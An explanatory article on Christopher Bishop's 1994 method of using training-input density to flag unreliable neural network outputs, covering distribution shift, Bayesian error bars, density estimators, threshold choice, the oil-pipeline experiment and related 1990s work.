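# Bishop's 1994 novelty detection method: using input density to flag unreliable neural network outputs

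## The problem: a trained network meets inputs unlike its training data

Novelty detection is the task of deciding whether a new input to a statistical model differs significantly from the data used to build the model. In 1994, Christopher Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* proposed it as a safeguard for neural networks in industrial use, because engineers found it hard to demonstrate that a trained network would keep producing reliable outputs in routine service. Bishop regarded inputs unlike the training data as an important potential source of errors. He proposed estimating how densely the training inputs fill each region of the input space and distrusting the network's output wherever that density is low. He tried the method on a network that monitors oil flow in pipelines carrying oil, water and gas together.

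A network needs a separate check of this kind because, once trained, it is a fixed formula. It returns an output for any list of numbers of the right length, including readings from a broken sensor or from a pipe in a condition absent from the training data. Its ordinary output doesn't show whether the training data contained similar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Hybrid Models* (Schlumbom, 2024) uses the term "silent failures" for highly confident, wrong predictions on inputs well outside the training data.

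Researchers now mostly call the task out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. An OOD input comes from a different distribution than the training data. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) credits Bishop with first suggesting generative models, which model the distribution of the data themselves, for OOD detection. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) still cites his paper.

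### Training pairs, test sets and density

These networks learn from pairs of an input x and a target t, the right answer for that input. *Validation and Verification of Embedded Neural Systems* (Paven, 1996), a master's thesis commissioned by the ship-classification society Lloyd's Register, gives the example of a distillation process. The input x holds temperature readings and collected volumes, and t holds the proportions of the chemical compounds in the distillate. This is a regression problem because the target is continuous. In a classification problem, the target is one of a few classes, such as whether a bearing is faulty or sound, given readings from a vibration sensor.

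Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce an error function that measures the gap between outputs and targets. Regression usually uses the sum of squared gaps, and the ideal output is then the average of the targets at each input. For classification, a suitable error function makes the outputs approximate the probability of each class given the input.

To check whether the network generalizes, developers hold back some pairs as a test set and measure the error on them. If these pairs come from the same pool as the training data, as they usually do, a low error is good evidence that the network will do well on other inputs from that pool. But the test error is an average over the test points, so it can be low even if the network makes large errors in regions of the input space that contain no test points.

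The mathematical guarantees of the period had the same limit. Paven describes one from computational learning theory for two-class problems. If a network misclassifies at most a fraction ε/2 of a sufficiently large training set, then with probability close to 1 it will misclassify at most a fraction ε of future examples. The theorem assumes that all future examples come from the same distribution as the training set, which may not hold once the network is in use.

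The input density, p(x), describes where training data are plentiful. Its integral over any region gives the probability that an input falls in that region, so a single value of p(x) is not a probability and can exceed 1. Density is a relative measure, so a low-density region may still hold a fair number of training points if the data set is large enough, as Paven points out.

Training data usually covers the input space thinly once a problem has more than a few inputs. To illustrate this, Paven divides the range of each input into ten intervals. One input gives ten boxes, two give a hundred, and ten, a common number in industrial modelling, give 10¹⁰. Training sets at the time generally held fewer than 10,000 examples, so they could occupy at most one box in a million. This calculation overstates the problem, because real inputs are correlated and many boxes correspond to states the machine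 can never reach. But the developer has no list of which empty boxes are impossible and which are merely unrecorded.

### What can change between training and use

Probability theory splits the joint density of inputs and targets into two factors:

p(x, t) = p(t | x) p(x)

The first factor, p(t | x), is the density of the target given the input, which is the relation the network is supposed to learn. The second factor, the input density, determines which inputs are likely to occur, and therefore where the training data contain evidence about that relation.

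Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data met in use. Splitting the joint distribution into p(x) and p(t | x) helps distinguish its kinds. Suppose someone trains a model of a ship's engine on data from calm seas, and the ship then sails into a storm. The engine runs at speeds and loads that were rare or absent in the training data, but the physics linking them to fuel consumption is the same, so only p(x) has changed. Now suppose the engine wears. It uses more fuel at the same speed and load, so p(t | x) has changed, though the inputs may look the same as before.

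A density check can detect the storm but not the wear, because it depends only on x. It can also raise concern when little is wrong. If the new inputs cluster in a region that the training data covered well, the network is as accurate at each of those inputs as before.

Paven recommended monitoring for both changes in operation, by checking that the input density stays roughly constant and that the actual values still fall within the network's error bars (estimates of the spread of the true value around the prediction) as often as the specification requires. The error bar check needs the actual values, and people often install a network because those are hard to get. The density check needs only the inputs, which seems to me the main practical attraction of Bishop's approach.

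Current terminology divides these cases slightly differently. Carpentries Incubator's *OOD detection*, a set of teaching materials, uses "covariate shift" for inputs from a domain where the distribution of features is drastically different, and "semantic shift" for inputs that belong to a class absent from training. A semantic shift usually disturbs both factors, because the inputs are unfamiliar and their correct label is not among those the network can output.

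A change in how common the known classes are also alters both factors, but it can be corrected without retraining the network. Bishop (1995), in *Neural Networks: A Principled Perspective*, explains the correction with a classifier that sorts medical images into normal and tumour. Because tumours are rare, developers may train the network on a much higher proportion of tumour images than occurs in the population. After training, they divide each output by the frequency of its class in the training set, multiply by the frequency in the population, and rescale the results to sum to 1. If tumours appear in half the training images but only 1 per cent of the population, an output of 0.9 for tumour becomes 0.018, and the output of 0.1 for normal becomes 0.198. Rescaling then gives a tumour probability of about 0.08. The correction assumes that the images within each class look the same as before,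 and it does not help with an image of a kind that neither class contained.

### Low confidence and novelty

Because a classifier's outputs are probabilities, a user can ignore the unsure ones. The reject option, which Bishop described in the same 1995 report, accepts a classification if the largest class probability reaches a threshold θ and otherwise leaves the case to, for example, a human expert. This rule catches inputs in regions where the known classes overlap, but it does not reliably catch novel inputs.

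A formula from the report shows how far the two can come apart, although Bishop derived it for another purpose, to justify the S-shaped function at a classifier's output. Take a single input variable and two classes, each with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) density of the same width. The probability of class 1 is then

P(C₁ | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a)), where a = wx + w₀

and w and w₀ are constants that depend on the centres, the width and the class frequencies. Put the centres at −1 and +1, with a standard deviation of 1 and equally common classes, and a becomes −2x.

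At x = 0 the probability of each class is one half, so the reject option rejects the input for any θ above 0.5, even though the input is not novel: the input density is highest there, at about 0.24. At x = −10 the density is only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹, but the probability of class 1 is within about two parts in a billion of 1, so no practical threshold would reject the input.

The arithmetic at x = −10 is correct. If the input must belong to one of the two classes, class 1 is far more likely. But the formula has no term for an input that belongs to neither.

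Real networks only approximate such formulas, and far from the training data they may not even do that. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) attribute the problem to training, which does not push a network to lower its confidence on novel inputs. They argue that this limits any detector that relies on output confidence. An ordinary regression network is even worse in this respect, because it outputs a number with no measure of confidence.

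### The validation debate of the 1990s

Bishop came to the problem from industry. He had worked on the theory of fusion plasmas before moving to AEA Technology, the commercial arm of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority. According to Scientific Computing World's *teaching computers think and play games*, the company wanted to diversify its research, and he suggested machine learning for fusion diagnostics. According to The Engineer's *machine learning expert prof chris bishop*, he became director of AEA Technology's Applied Neurocomputing Centre in 1990 and a professor at Aston University, in Birmingham, in 1993.

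Bishop published the pipeline work three times. *Neural network validation* (Bishop, 1993), a five-page paper for a conference in Brighton that May, still gave his address as AEA Technology at Harwell. *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, the version for the ICANN '93 conference in Amsterdam that September, has the same title as the 1994 journal paper. The three abstracts are nearly identical, so the main idea was evidently in place by the Brighton meeting.

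Other researchers were working on related problems at about the same time. Roberts and Tarassenko (1994), in *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, fitted a sum of Gaussian densities to the normal states of a system and used it to find epileptic seizures in medical recordings. They wanted to detect the novel events themselves, whereas Bishop wanted a warning about the output of a second model. Vasconcelos, Fairhurst and Bisset (1995), in *Efficient Detection of Spurious Inputs for Improving the Robustness of MLP Networks*, came closer to Bishop's purpose by studying spurious inputs to the multi-layer perceptron, the most common type of network at the time.

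In 1995 Bishop wrote that neural networks were still commonly considered unsuitable for safety-critical systems. He blamed much of this on how they were presented. Introductory texts relied on analogies with the brain, which are little help in verifying a system, and he could find no discussion of generalisation in the more than 800 pages of manuals for one major commercial package. He wanted engineers to treat networks as a branch of statistics. Assessing a prediction would then require understanding the distribution of the input data (he cited the 1994 paper here), the uncertainty in the network's parameters, and the intrinsic noise, meaning the scatter of target values at a fixed input.

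Lloyd's Register had a commercial interest in the problem because it assessed and certified safety-related software, expected products containing neural networks to arrive within a few years, and could be liable if a system failed under the conditions it had certified. Its usual methods relied on the program having been written to a detailed specification. A network has no such specification, because the exact function it should compute is unknown. Paven's year at Aston, the first phase of a planned three-year project, produced assessment guidelines and a trial of them on a detector of sleep disorders and an early-stage project on ignition timing. The guidelines stayed confidential, but the thesis explains the reasoning behind them.

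Much of that reasoning depends on the density of the training data. Paven proposed to call a region one of extrapolation if the training density there is below some threshold chosen by experience, though he conceded that this reading was arguable. Engineers commonly define interpolation as prediction between known points and extrapolation as prediction beyond them, and they trust interpolation more. Paven thought this definition too simple, because with several inputs it is unclear what "between" means, and even with one input the definition can mislead. If the training points are at 0 and 100, an input of 101 counts as extrapolation even though it is right beside a known point, while 50 counts as interpolation even though it is far from both.

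Density also matters for the test set, which in Paven's view should match the system in operation in how often each kind of input occurs as well as in the range it covers. Where it does not, the assessor can weight the error at each test point by the ratio

p_operation(x) / p_test(x)

so that inputs common in service count for more. This recovers the average error in service as long as the test set reaches every region that matters. Where it has no points, there is nothing to weight.

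Paven was wary of routine data cleaning because it can remove records of rare failures. Developers often discard outliers, which a density model helps to find, and records of rare failures can look just like outliers. A network trained without those records has to extrapolate when such a failure happens.

For systems in service, Paven advised that classifiers should be able to answer "I do not know" near a decision boundary, and that regression networks should supply error bars. If the method used to compute the error bars was biased, the system could also report the training density to show when they should not be trusted. Paven acknowledged that nobody can guarantee the collected data include every failure mode, and that a density model is hard to check because it has no target values to compare against. A density value also does not translate directly into a figure for accuracy. For regression,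 Paven cited work, including Bishop's, showing that error bars shrink as the training density rises. Paven found no comparable result for classification, and warned that a conversion worked out by trial might not satisfy the strictest safety requirements.

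## Why outputs are less reliable where training data are sparse

The work on error bars that Paven cited came from Bishop's group at Aston. In the textbook *Neural Networks for Pattern Recognition*, Bishop (1995) presents a simpler argument, about the quantity that training minimizes, as the basis of the 1994 procedure.

### The input density in the training error

Take a network with a single output y(x), trained to minimize the sum of squared gaps between outputs and targets. Halve the sum and divide it by the number of training pairs, so that it does not grow merely because there are more of them. As the data set grows, the result approaches an integral over the joint density of inputs and targets, which splits into p(t | x) and p(x):

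error = ½ ∫∫ [y(x) − t]² p(t | x) p(x) dt dx

Write E(t | x) for the average target at x. Adding and subtracting it turns y(x) − t into [y(x) − E(t | x)] + [E(t | x) − t]. Squaring this gives the square of each part plus a cross term. The cross term vanishes, because at any fixed x the targets deviate from their own average by zero on average. That leaves

error = ½ ∫ [y(x) − E(t | x)]² p(x) dx + ½ ∫ σ²(x) p(x) dx

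where σ²(x) is the variance of the targets at x. The second integral is the intrinsic noise. It does not contain y, so no choice of weights can change it. Training can only reduce the first integral, in which p(x) multiplies each squared mistake. A mistake at x therefore costs little where p(x) is small.

Suppose that 99 per cent of the inputs fall in region A and 1 per cent in region B. An output wrong by 1 throughout B adds ½ × 0.01 × 1² = 0.005 to the error. An output wrong by only 0.1 throughout A adds almost the same amount. If the network cannot fit both regions well, training will leave a large mistake in B to avoid a small one in A.

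A test set drawn from the same pool has the same weighting, so it will not reveal the problem. If the network fits A perfectly and is wrong by 1 in B, the root-mean-square test error is 0.1, ignoring noise. If operating conditions then change so that half the inputs fall in B, the error rises to 0.71, even though the network and the relation between input and target are unchanged.

Outputs in sparse regions can still be correct under the formula, because the first integral is zero when y(x) equals E(t | x) everywhere, and a small p(x) does not move that minimum. But Bishop lists three conditions for reaching it: the data set must be large enough to approximate an infinite one, the network must be flexible enough to represent the average target, and the optimizer must find the right minimum. Real training falls short on all of these to some degree, and an error of a given size adds less to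 the integral where p(x) is small. The optimizer, for example, usually changes the weights in small steps that follow the slope of the error. The slope with respect to the output at x is [y(x) − E(t | x)] p(x), so a mistake in a sparse region produces only a small correction. Where p(x) is zero, there is no correction, and the output depends entirely on the form of the network and on data from elsewhere.

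### Error bars and the number of nearby points

This argument shows where mistakes can survive training, but not how large they are likely to be. The 1994 paper also contained a conjecture about error bars. Williams, Qazaz, Bishop and colleagues took it up in 1995 in *On the Relationship between Bayesian Error Bars and the Input Data Density*.

Their approach is Bayesian. Instead of one best set of weights, it uses a probability distribution over all possible weights. This begins as a prior, a broad distribution chosen before seeing the data, and narrows as data come in. Sets of weights that fit the data about equally well can still give different outputs at a new x. The variance of those outputs, σ_w²(x), measures the weight uncertainty. The intrinsic noise has its own variance, σ_n², and because the two are independent they add up:

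σ_total²(x) = σ_w²(x) + σ_n²

The error bar is the square root of the total. This total excludes a third component, which arises when the model has the wrong form and is mentioned in a footnote in the paper.

Williams and colleagues worked mainly with generalized linear models, in which the output is a weighted sum of fixed functions of x, called basis functions. Once the noise level and the prior are fixed, the weight uncertainty in these models depends only on where the training inputs lie, not on the target values. This is why the input density might predict the weight uncertainty.

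In the easiest case the basis functions do not overlap: each is constant inside its own bin of the input space and zero elsewhere. The output in a bin then depends only on the targets in that bin, and with a negligible prior it is simply their average. The average of n independent values, each with noise variance σ_n², has variance σ_n²/n. If the whole data set has N points and the bin has volume V, the estimated density in the bin is p(x) = n/(NV). So n = N p(x) V, and

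σ_w²(x) ≈ σ_n² / (N p(x) V)

The variance due to weight uncertainty is inversely proportional to the input density.

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. In a bin with 40 points, the weight variance is 0.01/40 = 0.00025. Adding the noise variance of 0.01 and taking the square root gives an error bar of about 0.101. With one point in the bin, the weight variance is 0.01 and the error bar is about 0.141, so a fortyfold drop in density widens the error bar by only 40 per cent. In an empty bin the formula no longer applies, and the prior alone determines the variance. If the output has a prior standard deviation of 1, the error bar is about 1.005, roughly seven times as wide as with one point.

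Most practical models have overlapping basis functions, so each target also affects the output in neighbouring regions. Williams and colleagues account for this by writing the output at x as a weighted sum of all the training targets, and they call the pattern of weights the effective kernel. In dense regions, the kernel has a narrow peak at x and works like a bin with soft edges. The same formula holds approximately, with V now measuring the kernel's width, as long as the density hardly changes across that width.

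The kernel is quite different in sparse regions. In a model with 16 Gaussian basis functions, the kernels at two sparse inputs were wide and oscillating, and one had its largest values in the dense regions. The output at such inputs combines distant targets, with both positive and negative weights, and probably depends much more on the choice of basis functions than on nearby data.

### The experiments and their limits

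To test the relation, Williams and colleagues drew one-dimensional inputs from a mixture of two Gaussian densities. They fitted three models to 1,000 points. Each model had a constant term and 16 basis functions, which were Gaussian, S-shaped or polynomial. They also trained a multi-layer perceptron with two hidden units and seven weights on 200 points from a sine curve with noise of standard deviation 0.1. For all four models, a plot of 1/σ_w²(x) closely resembled the input density. For the Gaussian model, they also plotted the logarithm of 1/p(x) against the logarithm of σ_w²(x). The points lay near a line of slope 1, as inverse proportionality requires. Further trials, including one of a perceptron with two inputs, gave similar results.

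These are easy problems, with one or two inputs and plenty of data. The experiments also compare the density with the models' error bars, not their actual errors, so they confirm the mathematics but would not reveal a case in which the error bars were wrong.

Ancell, Bennett and colleagues (2022), in *An out-of-distribution discriminator based on Bayesian neural network epistemic uncertainty*, made a similar comparison using a newer kind of Bayesian network. They generated 2 × 2 pixel images from a known distribution, so they could calculate p(x) exactly, and trained the network on 5,000 of them to predict a weighted sum of the pixel values. They then computed the weight uncertainty for 3,000 images spread over the whole input space. On average, this uncertainty fell as the density rose, and they describe the two as approximately inversely proportional. But they measured uncertainty as a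 standard deviation, whereas the 1995 formula concerns the variance, so their result supports the direction of the relation better than its exact form.

Williams and colleagues acknowledged that the proportionality has little practical use. It holds at best where data are dense, and there the noise is much larger than the weight uncertainty. Their paper also shows that the weight variance, averaged over the training points, is at most the noise variance times the number of weights divided by N. For 17 weights and 1,000 points, this limit is 1.7 per cent of the noise variance, which would make the error bar less than 1 per cent wider.

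In sparse regions, where a warning would be useful, the theory gives only a general trend. Each training point reduces the weight variance nearby, over a distance set by the prior. Beyond that distance from every point, the variance stays at its prior level. Qazaz (1996), in the Aston doctoral thesis *Bayesian error bars for regression*, likewise found that adding a point cannot widen the error bars.

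Even a single data point greatly reduces the error bar near it, which is a problem if the model uses one noise level for all inputs. Suppose nearly all the data lie in one region with little noise, and one point lies far away. The noise estimate then comes almost entirely from the dense region. Near the isolated point, the total variance is less than twice this small estimate, so the error bar is narrow even though it is based on one example.

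The obvious remedy is to let the noise level vary with x, but it is hard to estimate from few data. Bishop and Qazaz showed in *Regression with Input-Dependent Noise* that maximum likelihood, the standard method, systematically underestimates the noise because the fitted curve follows some of the scatter in the targets. They generated 100 data sets of ten points each, with noise that grew away from the centre, and compared maximum likelihood with a Bayesian method that allows for uncertainty about the curve. The Bayesian noise estimates were much closer to the truth. The average log-likelihood of held-out targets was −1.38 per point for the Bayesian method, compared with −17.1 for maximum likelihood, even after they excluded the worst maximum-likelihood failures.

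### Where density and error come apart

The error bar analysis connects the input distribution with uncertainty in the parameters, at least for simple models. Noise in the targets is a separate source of uncertainty. A region can be full of training data and still have wide error bars because the targets there scatter widely, and a density test will not detect this.

How well a model's uncertainty reflects input density depends on the model. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, examined this with Gaussian processes, which put a probability distribution directly on functions and allow exact Bayesian calculations. A kernel function sets how strongly the function's values at two inputs are correlated. If this correlation depends only on the distance between the inputs and fades smoothly as they move apart, the uncertainty starts equally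 high everywhere and drops near the data, so it roughly reflects the density. But the Gaussian process that corresponds to an infinitely wide network with ReLU units, a standard modern design, has a different kind of kernel, and its uncertainty did not reflect the density well. Experiments with networks of ordinary width gave the same result.

They also imagine a case in which only two functions are possible and the two differ at every x. Data from one small region can show which is right, and then no uncertainty remains, even far from the data. A network's error bars may therefore be narrow in a region without data simply because of what the model assumes. This is a good reason to estimate the density separately, using only the inputs, as Bishop proposed.

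But if a model's assumptions are correct, its outputs can be accurate even where density is low. D'Angelo and Henning fitted data from a periodic function over a limited range. Outside that range, a model with the distance-based kernel became uncertain, while a model restricted to periodic functions continued the pattern confidently and correctly. Because p(x) was equally low for both, a density test would have flagged both models' outputs.

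Collecting more data does not necessarily fill a gap, either. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an example in which every training input is 0, and its label is a coin flip unrelated to the label at input 1. A single example at 1 would settle the label there, but no number of further examples at 0 helps to predict it. If a small share η of the inputs fall at 1, n examples are of almost no use until n reaches about 1/η. In the bin formula, this is when N p(x) V, the expected number of points in the bin, reaches about 1. If a machine condition makes up one record in 100,000, a set of 10,000 records will probably contain no example of it, so someone would have to record it deliberately.

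Outputs can also be wrong where training data are dense if the system wears, as the ship's engine does. The textbook assumes throughout that the process generating the data does not change over time. If wear shifts the average target by 0.5 in the bin with 40 points, the output there is wrong by about five error bars.

A badly fitted model can also make outputs unreliable, even if nothing in the world changes. If the true function rises steadily by 1 across that bin, a model that is flat inside it will be wrong by about 0.5 at each edge, and adding data points will not reduce this error. Williams and colleagues set this component of the error aside in their footnote.

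For classifiers, low density can accompany either a covariate shift, where known classes look different, or a semantic shift, where inputs belong to new classes. Semantic shifts are much more serious. In examples from Li, Lu and colleagues' *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), a network trained on handwritten characters may well read typed ones correctly, but a classifier of cats and dogs will always misclassify an aeroplane.

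Li and colleagues also point out that an input in a low-density region need not come from a different distribution. In the earlier example, one input in a hundred comes from region B even when the distribution has not changed. A test that flags B will flag those inputs whether or not the network handles them well.

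## Estimating the input density and setting a threshold

The density test runs alongside the network without changing it. Before the system goes into service, a developer fits a density model to the training inputs, ignoring the targets. In service, the software evaluates this model at each new input. If the density is below a chosen threshold, the software flags the network's output as unreliable or widens its error bar. Neither the density model nor the threshold is straightforward to choose.

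### Density models

The simplest density estimate is a count. If K of the N training inputs fall in a small region of volume V around x, then

p(x) ≈ K / (NV)

The bin formula for weight uncertainty used the same relation. Bishop points out in his textbook that the region must meet conflicting requirements. It must be large enough to hold many points, or the count will depend mostly on chance, but small enough that the density hardly varies inside it.

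Suppose the training set consists of 1,000 values of a single input, drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The true density is 0.399 at x = 0 and 0.0044 at x = 3. Densities can range over many powers of ten, so their natural logarithms, here −0.92 and −5.42, are easier to compare. A window of width 0.1 holds on average about 40 points at 0 and 0.4 at 3. The estimate at 0 is typically off by about 16 per cent. At 3, the window is usually empty, which gives an estimate of zero, while a single point gives an estimate of 0.01, more than twice the true value.

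A kernel estimator replaces the hard-edged window with a smooth one. With Gaussian kernels and d inputs, the formula is

p(x) = (1/N) Σₙ (2πh²)^(−d/2) exp(−‖x − xₙ‖² / 2h²)

where the sum runs over the training inputs xₙ. Each training input adds a small Gaussian hill centred on itself, and h, the kernel width, sets how far the hill spreads. Bishop plots this estimate for a data set whose true density has two peaks. At h = 0.2 the peaks merge into one, while at h = 0.01 the curve is full of spikes that reflect the particular sample.

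Either mistake would harm a novelty detector. The kernel estimate, averaged over many possible training sets, equals the true density blurred by the kernel. In the example, h = 1 turns the standard normal into a normal distribution with variance 2. The average estimate at x = 3 is then 0.030, compared with a true density of 0.0044, so the detector could miss a novel input there. If h is 0.01, a training input 0.1 away is ten kernel widths away and adds almost nothing to the estimate. Training inputs near x = 3 lie about 0.2 apart, so most ordinary new inputs there would get an estimated density close to zero.

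The developer cannot choose h by maximizing the likelihood of the training inputs, because that likelihood grows without limit as h shrinks and the density becomes a spike at each input. The average log-likelihood of held-out inputs does not have this problem, so the developer can use it to compare widths. Another approach fixes K and expands the region around x until it contains K points, which smooths more where data are sparse. But the resulting estimate falls off so slowly far from the data that its integral over the whole space is infinite, so, as Bishop notes, it is not a true density.

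Kernel estimators also have to store every training input and evaluate a kernel for each one whenever a new reading arrives. A Gaussian mixture is cheaper:

p(x) = Σⱼ P(j) (2πσⱼ²)^(−d/2) exp(−‖x − μⱼ‖² / 2σⱼ²)

The sum now runs over M components, where M is usually much smaller than N. Each component has its own centre μⱼ, width σⱼ and weight P(j), and the weights add up to 1. M controls the smoothness of the estimate, much as the kernel width does. A model with too few components smooths out real structure, while one with too many fits random variation in the sample. With enough components and the right parameters, a mixture can approximate any continuous density as closely as desired.

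Fitting a mixture takes more work than storing the data. The usual method is the EM (expectation-maximization) algorithm, which alternates between estimating how likely each component is to have generated each training input and using those probabilities to update the components' centres, widths and weights. EM can converge to a poor solution. The likelihood also becomes infinite if a component shrinks onto a single data point, so the developer has to prevent this.

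Bishop's textbook shows that a radial basis function network can itself supply most of the density model. Each basis function, commonly a Gaussian, responds to one part of the input space. One way to place these functions is to fit a Gaussian mixture to the inputs. Prediction does not then require the mixture weights, so a developer would normally discard them. Bishop advises keeping them because, together with the basis functions, they give p(x), which can be used to assign error bars according to the novelty of the input. He cites the 1994 paper for this.

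All of these models are least reliable in sparse regions, where the density threshold usually lies. Maximum likelihood fits a density model by its average log-likelihood over the data, so errors where data are rare have little effect on the fit. The same weighting by p(x) allows large errors in sparse regions when a regression network is trained. Bishop considers this weighting reasonable for density estimation in general, since a model should be most accurate where data are most likely.

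### Setting the threshold

One way to set the threshold is to fix the rate of false alarms. In the example, 1 per cent of normal inputs lie beyond ±2.58, so flagging them requires a cut-off at the log density there, −4.24. In practice the developer does not know the true density, but can compute the log-likelihoods of held-out inputs and use the value that 1 per cent of them fall below. Even 1 per cent may be too high, because a system that takes a reading every four seconds would produce about 216 false alarms a day.

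Using the training inputs for this step would set the threshold too high, because each one lies at the peak of its own kernel. With 1,000 inputs and h = 0.01, that kernel alone contributes 0.040 to the density, so no training input could score below 0.040. The density at the correct cut-off is only 0.0145, so the developer would flag many ordinary inputs.

Noise in the density estimate also makes the test unreliable near the threshold. An input of 2.5 should pass, since its true log density is −4.04. But the window of width 0.1 around it contains only 1.75 training points on average, and the estimate exceeds the threshold only if there are at least two. In nearly half of all training sets of this size, there would be fewer, and the test would flag the input.

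A more principled threshold comes from treating the test as a choice between two classes, normal and novel. This requires a density for novel inputs, which the developer by definition has no data to estimate. The simplest assumption is that they are spread uniformly over some region of volume U, so that their density is 1/U everywhere in it. If π is the prior probability that an input is novel, Bayes' theorem gives

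P(novel | x) = (π/U) / [π/U + (1 − π) p(x)]

Here p(x) is the density of normal inputs, as estimated from the training set. It is the only part of the formula that varies with x, so P(novel | x) exceeds one half exactly when

p(x) < π / [(1 − π) U]

The two-class decision is now a cut-off on the input density. Smyth made this assumption in *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems*, using a flat density over a bounded range of values in a system that detects faults in the large antennas the Jet Propulsion Laboratory uses to track spacecraft. He thought specifying a threshold directly was problematic and saw the prior as a way to determine one automatically. But he also called choosing a density for data of unknown origin "basically ill-posed".

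The threshold depends heavily on what the developer assumes. The table applies several rules to the standard normal example. One rule flags an input if the window of width 0.1 would hold less than one training point on average, because the bin formula for weight uncertainty breaks down at about that density. The Bayesian rule assumes that 1 per cent of inputs are novel and that these are uniformly distributed between −10 and 10.

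| Rule | Density threshold | Log density | Flags inputs beyond | Normal inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate of 1% | 0.0145 | −4.24 | ±2.58 | 1% |
| Under one point per window, N = 1,000 | 0.01 | −4.61 | ±2.72 | 0.7% |
| Under one point per window, N = 100,000 | 0.0001 | −9.21 | ±4.07 | 0.005% |
| Novel more likely than normal | 0.0005 | −7.59 | ±3.65 | 0.03% |

With 100,000 training inputs, the rule based on a fixed false alarm rate still flags every input beyond ±2.58, even though the window at that point would contain about 145 training inputs and the network might be quite accurate there. The rule finds unusual inputs, which are not always the ones for which the network has little evidence.

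The Bayesian rule can also weight the two kinds of error differently. If missing a novel input is c times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is c times as high. Under the assumptions in the table, a false alarm rate of 1 per cent is the best choice only if a miss is about 29 times as bad.

The assumed region matters more as the number of inputs grows. Doubling the range allowed for a single input halves the threshold, but doubling it for each of 12 inputs divides the threshold by 4,096. Uniformity also depends on how the developer records the data, because a quantity uniform on a linear scale is not uniform on a logarithmic one. Smyth advised constraining the features as tightly as prior knowledge allows, since a narrower region makes novelty easier to detect.

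Smyth did not have to reduce the result to a yes or no. For a classifier, he multiplied each of the network's class probabilities by the probability that the input is not novel:

P(class i | x) = P_network(class i | x) × [1 − P(novel | x)]

This supplies the term missing from the earlier example of two Gaussian classes centred at −1 and +1. At x = −10, the network gave class 1 a probability of almost 1, although the input density was only 5 × 10⁻¹⁹. If 1 per cent of inputs are novel and uniformly distributed between −20 and 20, the probability of class 1 drops to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, and nearly all the probability goes to the novel class.

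### The oil-pipeline experiment

Bishop's test case came from offshore oil production. According to *Multiphase Flow Monitoring in Oil Pipelines* (1995), producers use pipelines that carry oil, water and gas together because separating them at sea is expensive. They need a meter to find the oil fraction and flow rates within the mixture, so that they can manage the reservoir and measure the oil when it changes hands.

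The measurements come from gamma rays sent through the pipe, so no instrument has to enter the flow. Each substance absorbs part of the beam. If ℓ is the length of the beam's path through a substance and a is that substance's absorption coefficient, then

ln(I₀ / I) = a_oil ℓ_oil + a_water ℓ_water + a_gas ℓ_gas

where I₀ is the intensity of the beam without absorption by the fluids and I is the measured intensity. The coefficients depend on the energy of the rays, so measuring at two energies gives two equations. The three lengths must also add up to the known distance across the pipe, which gives a third equation, enough to solve for all three.

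But the lengths along one beam do not determine how much of the whole pipe each substance fills. Suppose a vertical beam through the centre passes through equal lengths of liquid and gas. If the liquid lies at the bottom with gas above it, it fills half the pipe. If the liquid forms a ring around the wall with gas in the middle, the gas core has half the pipe's diameter and a quarter of its area, so the liquid fills three quarters of the pipe.

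Several beams together give information about the arrangement of the oil, water and gas, called the phase configuration. *Analysis of Multiphase Flows Using Dual-energy Gamma Densitometry and Neural Networks* describes networks that determine this configuration and the fractions of oil, water and gas from the beam measurements. It compares linear and non-linear networks and finds that the approach can reach high accuracy without the uncertainties of a physical model of the flow. It also introduces a new technique for validating the network's output.

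In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, Bishop used the pipeline problem to study how the reliability of a network's outputs relates to the novelty of its inputs, and to demonstrate his procedure for measuring that novelty. The problem suits this purpose because real flows take many configurations, and a training set may well omit some of them. An omitted configuration can produce combinations of beam readings that are absent from the training data.

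An experiment of this kind can show whether the density test detects the novel inputs chosen for it and whether the network's errors are larger on them, but it cannot give a detection rate for kinds of novelty nobody thought to include. Like wear in the ship's engine, a change in the water's salinity could escape the test at any threshold, because salty water absorbs more gamma radiation than fresh water, particularly at low energies, and familiar readings could therefore correspond to different fractions. Later work on images showed that success with a modest set of beam measurements does not imply success with many thousands of input variables.

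### Other methods of the 1990s and the question of priority

Smyth's antenna monitor, tested on a 34-metre antenna at Goldstone, California, gives separate evidence that a density model can usefully supplement a network. Every four seconds, the software condensed readings from the pointing system into 12 features. A network used all 12 to distinguish normal operation from three known faults. Because density models scale poorly with the number of inputs, Smyth fitted a mixture of ten Gaussians to only the two features he judged most sensitive to changes in the system. A hidden Markov model, which allows for a system's tendency to stay in its current state, then smoothed the probabilities over time.

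In a trial lasting about an hour, Smyth introduced two known faults for 15 minutes each. Between the eighth and tenth minutes, before either fault, the monitor reported an unknown state. This looked like a false alarm until he found large disturbances of unknown origin in the original sensor data. Without the density model, the network also detected a problem at that time but classified it as one of the known faults.

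Smyth also left known faults out of the network's training and then presented them to the monitor, which classified all of them as unknown. A density-based classifier without the network was about as good at detecting unknown states but significantly worse at telling the known ones apart, which supports Bishop's use of a separate density model as a check on a network. These results are encouraging, but the omitted faults were common ones that Smyth already knew how to reproduce, and rare faults may look more like normal operation.

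Roberts and Tarassenko, who worked on epileptic seizures, tried to reduce the number of thresholds chosen by rule of thumb. Their Gaussian mixture grew during training, and they reused the threshold from that process as the boundary for new data. This removes one arbitrary choice, but the remaining threshold still determines what counts as novel.

Schoelkopf, Williamson and colleagues (1999), in *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection*, avoided estimating the density at all. They looked for a simple region such that a new point from the same distribution would fall outside it with a probability chosen in advance. To do this, they learned a function that is positive inside the region and negative outside, built from kernels centred on what may be a small subset of the training inputs. For the standard normal example and a probability of 1 per cent, a good region would be the interval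 from −2.58 to 2.58.

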